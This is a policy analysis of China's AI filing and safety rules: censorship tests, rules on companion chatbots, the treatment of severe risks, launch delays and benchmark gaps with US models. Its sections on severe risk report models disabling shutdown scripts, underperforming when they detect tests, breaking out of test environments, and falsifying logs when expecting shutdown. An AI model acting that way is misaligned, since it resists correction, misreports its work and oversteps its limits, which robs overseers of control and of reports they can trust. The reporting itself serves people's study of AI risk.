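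Some of this slant would exist without any filing tests. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models gave more favorable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Their American developers did not have to pass China's filing tests when they built them. The study links the effect to state-controlled media, which shape the Chinese text that models learn from.

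### Does passing make a model worse?

Political control could weaken a model in general, because filtering removes knowledge along with forbidden opinions, and a model trained to evade some questions might become evasive about others. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu tested four Chinese models in 2024 and described a noticeable trade-off between content control and the ability to answer open-ended questions. Asked whether China has the rule of law, Alibaba's Qianwen gave a fairly good answer on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. The version on a Chinese platform followed the official line but included stray phrases such as "the rule of Frosty" and "tomato trade".

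That is one odd answer from an early model, and Yu also found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Later evidence supports this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusals on material from Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals included articles on freedom of speech and liberalism in China, but on a broad range of subjects it was about as willing to answer as its American rivals.

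Models may also retain political knowledge after being trained not to share it. *Refusal Steering* reports getting one of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer political questions that it normally refused. When asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the model gave a balanced answer. If it had never learned about the subject, removing the refusal would not have produced a useful reply.

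Content controls sometimes affect harmless subjects too. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal. Such mistakes annoy users but have little to do with whether a model can write software or prove a theorem.

Refusal rates are only a rough guide to capability. A better test would compare the same model's performance in mathematics, coding and science before and after compliance training. Still, Colville and colleagues describe Chinese models as consistently achieving top benchmark scores, which would be hard to reconcile with a large general loss of capability.

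Data rules could in principle do more harm than refusals. The 2024 document prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, this would have excluded Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocked entirely in 2015. The 2025 standard has no such clause. It still requires developers to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but it sets no ratio, so they can probably use a lot of foreign text.

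The more certain burden is staff time, because people have to write and update the questions, read thousands of samples and grade the answers. Yu reports that DeepSeek assigned twenty people to build safety test cases, though it would presumably have needed some of those cases anyway. A company the size of Alibaba can easily spare the staff, but a startup with a few dozen engineers could have to divert a noticeable share of the people who would otherwise be improving the model.

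## Do the rules also protect against dangerous AI?

China's rules protect users from many ordinary harms, and since July 2026 they have also covered emotional dependence on chatbots. But they require developers to do very little about severe harm before a launch, meaning large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Chinese officials now discuss these dangers openly in some detail, but nearly everything they have published about them is non-binding guidance.

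| Aim | Binding before launch | Guidance only | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of political content | Security assessment, refusal test, officials' own tests | Little of importance | Checks on models that the public can't use |
| Protection of users | The same assessment, for discrimination, privacy and similar wrongs; an extra one for companion services | Advice on handling incidents | A clear definition of a companion service |
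| Prevention of severe harm | Some overlap with banned content, such as terrorism; ethics review of projects | AI Safety Governance Framework; voluntary company pledges | Required tests of hacking skill, weapons knowledge or loss of control |

The imbalance stems from the security assessment's original purpose. As Sheehan explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), the CAC designed the assessments in its early algorithm rules to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Extreme risks were still marginal in Chinese policy at the time.

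The tests for banned content give a little protection against severe harm. The refusal test covers terrorism and extremism, and a request for help making a bomb would be an obvious question to include. But the test shows only whether the model refuses such requests, and a model that refuses may still contain a lot of dangerous information.

Newer rules, issued on 2 April 2026 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies, require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a review by experts, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI. The ethics reviews cover research and development, which the Interim Measures leave out. Their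 effect is hard to predict because institutions review their own projects or pay a service center to do it, and the supporting standards were still being planned in the spring.

### Companion services

The strongest new protection for users concerns AI companions, chatbots that take on a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC and four other agencies issued the rule on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes it as the world's first national regulation devoted to such services. The rule doesn't cover customer service bots, study aids or work assistants unless they offer sustained emotional interaction.

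Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and they need a parent's consent to serve children under 14. If a user seems to be in danger of suicide, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Article 8 also bans pandering to users so much that they become dependent. The ordinary filing tests could hardly detect this, because graders read answers one at a time and dependence builds up over weeks of conversation.

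Article 22 requires a security assessment when a provider first launches a companion service, when it makes a major technical change, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly threshold is low for China, where ByteDance's Doubao, a general chatbot that used to offer companions, has about 345 million monthly users. The assessment covers eight areas, including how the provider handles training data, who the users are, and how the service protects minors and the elderly.

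A major technical change triggers a new assessment, so a companion provider that switches to a much better model probably has to assess its service again. It is less clear whether the provider must also wait for officials to approve the result. The general filing rules, by contrast, leave open whether such a switch requires a new assessment.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice lists one human-like interaction service among the new filings for September and October. This is probably the first under the new rule, though the notice doesn't describe it as the first or name the provider. The listing suggests that companion services go through the existing filing system rather than a separate one. One filing is very few for a market that Roeingh puts at about 50 billion yuan (€6.4 billion) in 2025. Other providers may have been waiting for approval or may be relying on earlier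 filings.

Some large companies withdrew their companions instead. Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and Alibaba ended the one in Qianwen on the day the rule took effect. ByteDance shut the feature in Doubao but gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app. The rule very likely caused these withdrawals, given their timing, even though it doesn't ban companions for adults. Many users were upset, and some mourned characters they had talked to for years.

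Regulators had motives beyond protecting users. The rule also bans companion content that endangers state security, and Roeingh notes that observers have linked the rule to China's falling birth rate, since young people might choose virtual partners over real ones. Regulators also gave way to industry on several points. According to AI Safety in China, the December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts, while the final text calls for "necessary intervention measures". Age checks are weak in practice because children can use another person's ID.

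### Severe harm in the governance frameworks

Severe risks appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has issued every September since 2024. Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI could help people gain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and, as an extreme case, that AI could become self-aware and escape human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration, and version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles.

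Version 2.0 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open models. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts found this remedy unsatisfying but considered the warning itself a significant development.

A year later, the dangers were less hypothetical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. Version 3.0 has a separate entry for cyberattacks that an AI agent starts on its own while pursuing a legitimate task, and a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface also raises the possibility that AI could improve itself faster than humans can control it.

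Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the drafting, so these concerns presumably have the regulator's approval. But the framework's opening section calls AI innovation the "first priority", and the framework's only proposal on catastrophic risk is to study norms that everyone could agree on. Its list of security risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software, as well as data poisoning and false answers.

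China's leaders have made similar statements. In July 2024 the party leadership called for an oversight system for AI safety, in a passage that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan points out that the same document deals with AI-generated content in a separate passage, so this one was probably about large-scale threats to the public. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors that view.

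On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. However, according to *AI Safety in China*, an earlier report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority risk because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

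### Is any of this a condition of filing?

As of early December 2026, no published rule appears to require a test for severe risks as a condition of filing. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as non-mandatory guidance, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that the national AI security standards of 2025, including the filing standard, addressed only current harms. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI but, in the newsletter's interpretation, gives developers no new binding duties. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include a general AI law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

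Zhang and colleagues were still recommending in June 2026 that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk, which suggests that the filing did not already include them.

Officials could still ask for such tests informally. Filing practice has gone beyond the written law before, and outsiders might not hear of it. But a remark by Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical center, makes this less likely. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that regular expert testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails was a gap that urgently needed filling. If officials don't yet regularly test guardrails, they almost certainly don't regularly test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

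Guidance can later become a requirement. TC260, which wrote the forerunner of the filing standard, now has a working group on AI safety. In spring 2026 it proposed eight new standards for AI agents, including one on security testing, and gave six of them priority for the next year or two. The report behind these proposals deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. Even if the CAC adds these standards to the filing requirements, they may cover only a small part of the severe risks.

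### How Chinese models perform on severe risks

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests leading models for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index on record rose during 2025 by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. A single high-risk model can set each record, so these increases don't show that the typical model became more dangerous.

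The results for 2026 look worse. For the first quarter, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had just moved to a new version, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase. These headline findings cover frontier models in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Chinese models.

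The evidence on Chinese models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is more direct. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

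According to Zhang and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported in November 2025 on safeguards in fifteen coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. AI Safety in China gave a harsher summary of what appear to be the same tests, saying that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. All three developers also offer chatbots to the Chinese public and so work under the filing rules, which evidently have not led them to fix the problem.

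### Could regulators use the filing tests against severe risks?

The filing system already has several features that a system for controlling severe risks would need. Officials can test a model before launch and withhold the filing number until they are satisfied, and companies are used to numerical pass marks. Guangzhou also asks for an unmoderated test account, which testers of dangerous skills would want because safeguards can fail. Zhang and colleagues argue that these requirements could be extended to more severe threats. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require the state's approval before launch.

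Chinese researchers have also described how the tests could work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. To check for biological risk, a developer would test its model with questions about hazardous biology and laboratory work. If the model came close to a yellow line, the developer would add safeguards and oversight before going further. If it crossed a red line, the developer might have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

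The laboratory has since run such tests itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) assessed models on five kinds of frontier risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that Chinese regulations could incorporate evaluations from laboratories like this one. Such a requirement might not be entirely new to companies, since seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, pledged in December 2024 to assess safety before releasing models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skill, though it didn't publish the results.

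The most serious objection is that the tests come too late. Filing applies to public services, so officials may first see a model after it has been running inside the company for months. During the developer's own tests, a model could break into outside systems before anyone had applied for a filing number. Thieves could also steal a model before its launch, and a developer could publish the weights without opening a service in China. The ethics reviews happen earlier, but a committee that reviews a project before it starts has no model to test.

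Testing for severe risks also takes different skills. A person can grade a political answer by comparing it with a list. Testers who measure hacking skill have to build a simulated network, give the model tools, and let it work for hours or days. A test for biological weapons needs experts who can tell whether the model's instructions would work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, in which the people who know how to evaluate advanced models often have no power over policy, while the bodies with that power lack the skills.

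The scoring would have to change too. A pass mark of 90 percent may be acceptable for rude or biased answers, but it would be useless for help with weapons. If a model gave dangerous help in one attempt out of ten, a person who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of getting it at least once. A low score for dangerous abilities wouldn't be very reassuring either, since some models perform below their ability when they detect a test.

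Political obedience also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. A model can learn to avoid discussing the Tiananmen crackdown without learning to refuse requests for malware, although developers can use some of the same methods to teach both. Refusals do little to prevent loss of control, where an agent chooses a harmful way to do a harmless task. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that the models could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some falsified logs when they expected a shutdown.

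Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 but loss-of-control safety did not. This may be because developers mostly know how to teach models to refuse requests. That is only a guess, since other differences between the two kinds of risk could produce the same result.

The lack of skills looks like the easiest of these problems to solve. The CAC could hire the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a similar institute to run the tests, and it could limit the longer tests to the most capable new models, which are probably a small share of new filings. The timing is much harder to fix, because testing a model during training would require a legal power that the Interim Measures don't provide.

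## Did the rules delay launches in 2023 and 2024?

Waiting for government approval delayed some launches, in a few cases by months. The timing of approval determined when several Chinese chatbots opened to the public in August 2023, and some other firms later waited months for permission. The typical wait is much less certain, because developers rarely say when a product is ready and some of the longest waits also had other causes.

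### Ernie Bot and the first approvals

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. It gave no live demonstration, and users had to apply for access, according to *Chinese ChatGPT-alternatives receive government approval for widespread public access* (2023). KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* reports that the authorities announced the first group of eight approved products late on 30 August. Ernie Bot opened to everyone the next day, 168 days after its presentation.

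Eight developers opened their models that Thursday, according to Fan's *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (2023): Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They are very unlikely to have all finished on the same day, so approval must have set the date for most of them. Investors also seem to have regarded the missing approval as an obstacle, since Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8 percent on news of its approval, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023).

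The table gives three of the waits and divides them at 15 August, when the Interim Measures took effect.

| Service | First shown or released | Days before 15 August | Days from then to 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March 2023 | 152 | 16 |
| Zidong Taichu 2.0 (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | June 2023 | 46 to 75 | 16 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 18 August 2023 | 0 | 13 |

Doubao's 13 days may not have been a delay. ByteDance released the chatbot before the authorities announced any approvals, so the company may already have had permission, or the first release may have been limited.

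About nine tenths of Ernie Bot's wait came before the Interim Measures took effect, so the Measures can't have caused most of it. There was no draft for the first 26 days, and the draft of 11 April, which called for a security assessment before launch, wasn't binding. Companies still had reason to wait, because the deep-synthesis provisions already covered chatbots. Bit Wise says that in the summer of 2023 the state also used a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which involved the police. The lighter algorithm filing evidently wasn't enough for a public launch, since Baidu had a large-model algorithm on the official deep-synthesis list by 20 June but Ernie Bot stayed closed to the general public for another 72 days.

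The final Measures may even have shortened the wait, because they gave officials settled rules for approving products. The first approvals came 15 days after the Measures took effect.

Ernie Bot was also probably not ready in March. Many people found it mediocre and worse than ChatGPT, and the weak debut alarmed investors. According to Fortune (2023), Baidu said in June that a newer version surpassed the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general abilities. Although this was the company's own claim, June is a more plausible date for when the product was ready. Counting from June, approval delayed Baidu by two to three months, at most about half of the 168 days.

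A company's location may have affected its place in the queue. The first eight developers were all headquartered in Beijing or Shanghai, according to TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023). Huawei and Tencent in Shenzhen and iFlytek in Hefei were still preparing to open. Alibaba, in Hangzhou, wasn't on the list either, but a source at its cloud unit said its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, had completed the filing. The chatbot's filing number, given in The Paper's *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026), ends in 20230901. If that is a date, Alibaba was at most a few days behind the first group.

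### What testing demanded in 2024

Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* summarizes two July 2024 investigations of the approval process, one by the Financial Times and one by the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Times reported that the CAC was requiring elaborate reviews of models from ByteDance, Alibaba and the startups Moonshot and 01.AI.

Some of these companies already had approved products. ByteDance was in the first group approved in August 2023, and *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, June 2024) reported that the CAC had approved all the leading platforms and some startups, including 01.AI. So the reviews probably continued after a company's first approval, and they may have delayed new services or large upgrades as well as newcomers. But the Financial Times may have been describing earlier reviews, so this evidence is only suggestive.

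The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a company had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers. They said it also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The published minimums are 2,000 test questions and 500 questions to refuse. If the sources were right, officials expected at least ten times as many questions, or companies thought they did.

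At a rough estimate of five minutes to write and check each question, 20,000 questions would take one person about 1,700 hours, and 70,000 would take about 5,800. Twenty people, the number DeepSeek reportedly assigned to building safety tests, could finish in two to seven weeks. A startup that could spare only three would need between 14 weeks and almost a year. But a company could have another model draft many of the questions, and it could do much of the work while its own model was still training. The work would then add little to the launch delay, although it would still cost money.

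Axios goes further and argues that censorship was slowing China's AI progress overall, because developers had to search their training data for forbidden material and use computing power on guardrails. That is plausible, but the figures it cites describe the amount of work involved and none documents a delayed launch, so they are better evidence that approval took a lot of work than that it was slow.

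### Companies that waited and companies that left

*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the clearest statement that the rules delayed launches. Sheehan writes that the testing requirements initially slowed the deployment of Chinese models, and that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them go ahead. Others, after seeing the requirements, moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI.

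Sheehan doesn't name these companies or say how many there were. But the admission is more credible because delays are awkward for the article's main argument, that regulation and competitiveness are compatible. Sheehan also thinks enforcement has since become far more streamlined, because regulators learned about the technology through years of meetings with companies.

Launch records omit companies that gave up on a public chatbot, so the rules may have affected which products existed more than when they appeared. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that companies might increasingly turn to business customers, or launch abroad first while they waited for approval at home. It based this prediction on incentives and gave no examples of companies that had done either.

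Companies also had good commercial reasons to leave the chatbot market. Triolo and Schaefer counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models in mid-2024, many of them short of investment and computing power. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued that China needed only two or three really good models to get businesses using generative AI. A small company with a mediocre chatbot might have turned to factory software even if it had needed no approval. Sheehan doesn't separate this commercial motive from the wish to avoid the approval process.

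### The models without a filing

Only about 45 percent of the 305 large models that 36Kr counted in May 2024 had completed the filing. Bit Wise cautions that the state hadn't necessarily refused the rest, since some developers may never have planned a public launch.

If none of the 60 models from academic institutes had a filing, about 108 other models also lacked one. Officials were completing about 16 filings a month in that first year, so if all 108 had been waiting, a company joining the back of the queue would have waited about seven months. The real queue was almost certainly shorter because some developers never applied, so a typical wait of a few months is more plausible than a year. This calculation assumes that 36Kr found nearly every model and that officials handled applications in order. Neither is certain, and a company that needed many rounds of correction could have waited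 much longer than average.

### Apple's wait

Apple has waited far longer than Baidu did. Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, came out in the United States in October 2024, but as of early December 2026 the public in mainland China doesn't have it. Developers there began testing the features on 4 November, and MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported on 2 December that the public release would follow that month. The first version has 18 features, including live call translation and message proofreading, but leaves out the latest Siri upgrade.

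Most of this wait came after 2024, so it is weak evidence of how fast officials worked in the regime's first year. But Apple's case provides unusually good evidence of when a product was ready. In March 2026 the features appeared on iPhones in mainland China by mistake, and Apple withdrew them. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports* cites the reporter Mark Gurman as saying that they had been ready for months and were still awaiting approval. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* reports that a Shanghai lawyer, You Yunting, said the accident exposed Apple to administrative penalties.

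The regulator's review accounted for between 13 and 18 months of the wait for Apple Intelligence. Apple and its Chinese partner, Alibaba, submitted several jointly developed products to the CAC early in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). On 15 July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence among seven approved services for phones.

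Before a consumer launch, Apple also needed the industry ministry to update the network permits for its phones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The ministry issued the new permit for one model, the iPhone Duo, on 29 September. These permits fall under telecommunications regulation, so the months after July weren't a delay under the Interim Measures. Some of that time may have been spent preparing the software update.

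Trade politics probably lengthened the wait as well. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the applications had stalled amid tensions between the United States and China. Apple's filing number, which contains the digits 20250616, is weak evidence for the same explanation. The Paper doesn't explain them, but the corresponding digits in Alibaba's number give 1 September 2023, one day after TechNode reported that Alibaba had completed its filing. If Apple's digits also mark the end of the review, officials had finished reviewing the service by 16 June 2025 and then kept it off the public list for 13 months, a delay that would have had little to do with testing. The digits could instead record the date of an application or some other internal step.

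Apple also needed time to find a local partner. American models are unavailable in mainland China, partly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ban Chinese users or restrict access, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026). Apple reportedly held talks with Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba's chairman confirmed its partnership with Apple in February 2025, four months after Apple's AI tools launched in the United States. Apple then trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*. No foreign company had previously won approval to offer its own model in China, so officials had no precedent to follow.

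Chinese phone makers had an easier time. Huawei and other local brands sold phones with AI assistants while Apple waited, even though Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia were on the same July list as Apple. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes that list as the first approval of models made specifically for smartphones. The earlier assistants may have relied on models in data centers that already had a filing, or officials may have been more lenient with domestic companies. Either way, Apple's wait is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer faced. It does show how useful the filing system can be in a trade dispute, since the regulator has no deadline and doesn't have to give the applicant a public explanation.

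### Chips, a late start and unfinished products

Chinese chatbots would have come out later than ChatGPT even without any rules. Sheehan points out that China's best models were already far behind their American competitors when the Interim Measures took effect. That late start can explain much of the gap between ChatGPT's launch and Ernie Bot's, but not why finished chatbots did not open until 31 August, all at once.

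Chip shortages also mainly delay training. Triolo and Schaefer named access to computing power and the regulatory environment as the two main obstacles for Chinese AI companies seeking profits in 2024. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had stockpiled enough advanced chips for several years, while startups often had to rent computing power from them. US export controls had applied since 2022, and the United States tightened them in October 2023, too late to affect the first approvals. For a startup launching in 2024, a lack of chips may well have caused a longer delay than the filing did.

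Unfinished products distort the launch record more seriously, because time spent finishing a chatbot after its announcement looks like time spent waiting for approval. Companies under pressure to answer ChatGPT had good reason to present their chatbots early and improve them in private, as Baidu appears to have done.

A company without enough servers for the whole country might also make people apply for access, as Baidu did in March 2023. Baidu claimed 200 million Ernie Bot users by April 2024, which it might have struggled to serve a year earlier. A shortage of servers could explain part of Baidu's slow start, but it can't explain why a small startup and a research institute opened their models on the same day as Baidu.

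## Have the rules slowed Chinese AI overall?

The filing rules have probably delayed the best Chinese models by a few months at most, and perhaps hardly at all. Nobody has measured the effect, so this is a judgment about what is plausible. A shortage of computing power seems to have slowed them much more.

### What the filing counts show

More services complete filing each year. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the regulator's totals as 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

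| Date | Completed filings | Filings per month since the previous date | App registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | 14, counting from 15 August | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 | 955 |

App registrations rose from about 28 a month in 2025 to 52 a month in 2026, slightly more than the number of filings.

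The pace of filing varies within a year. Only 48 services completed filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). That is 24 a month, less than half the average for the year so far. The Chinese New Year holiday fell in February and probably explains part of the dip. The rate rose to about 48 a month from March to June and about 64 from July to October.

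A rising completion rate doesn't show that waits are getting shorter, because the number of pending applications is unknown. At 50 completions a month, a queue of 100 applications would take about two months to clear, and a queue of 500 would take ten.

Many of the filings aren't for new models either. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), companies developed 92 of the city's 201 filed models independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning models that already had a filing. Eighty of the 201 serve particular fields, such as education or manufacturing. If the share of independently developed models were the same nationwide, they would account for about 570 of the 1,245 filings. The real number is probably lower, because Beijing has an unusually large share of the leading developers.

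Very few of those 570 would be near the frontier. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models. The filing rules could hold back those organizations while letting hundreds of small services through, or block hundreds of small services without affecting the frontier. The filing counts are therefore a fair guide to how widely AI products are spreading in China but a poor guide to how fast the best models are improving.

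### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Most careful estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

CAISI's method comes from school testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and gave equal weight to five fields: cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

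How far V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked about as capable as American models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which developers can't easily train for. In one mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

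CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, found a similar gap over a longer period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

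The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed unevenly. In late 2022, Chinese developers faced new American limits on chip exports and the arrival of ChatGPT. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many of them began by building on Llama, an open model from Meta. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. By December 2025, the best Chinese models were tied for first place with American ones on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But Epoch AI's index, which uses a broader set of tests, showed a larger gap. It put DeepSeek-V3.2, released that month, about level with o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released more than seven months earlier.

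Two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 came closer. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a gap of about six months. On 16 July the Beijing startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that China had caught up.

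That claim was too strong. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with earlier American models on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary score for Epoch AI's index. The second figure is the better guide to general ability, because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly put the gap at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

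| Chinese model | Source | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Index of many benchmarks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 | 16 benchmarks, some private |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 | Match with GPT-5.2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Preliminary score on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |

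K3 was much further behind in some fields. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the strongest American models gained full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 also did far worse in the hardest mathematics than in web design.

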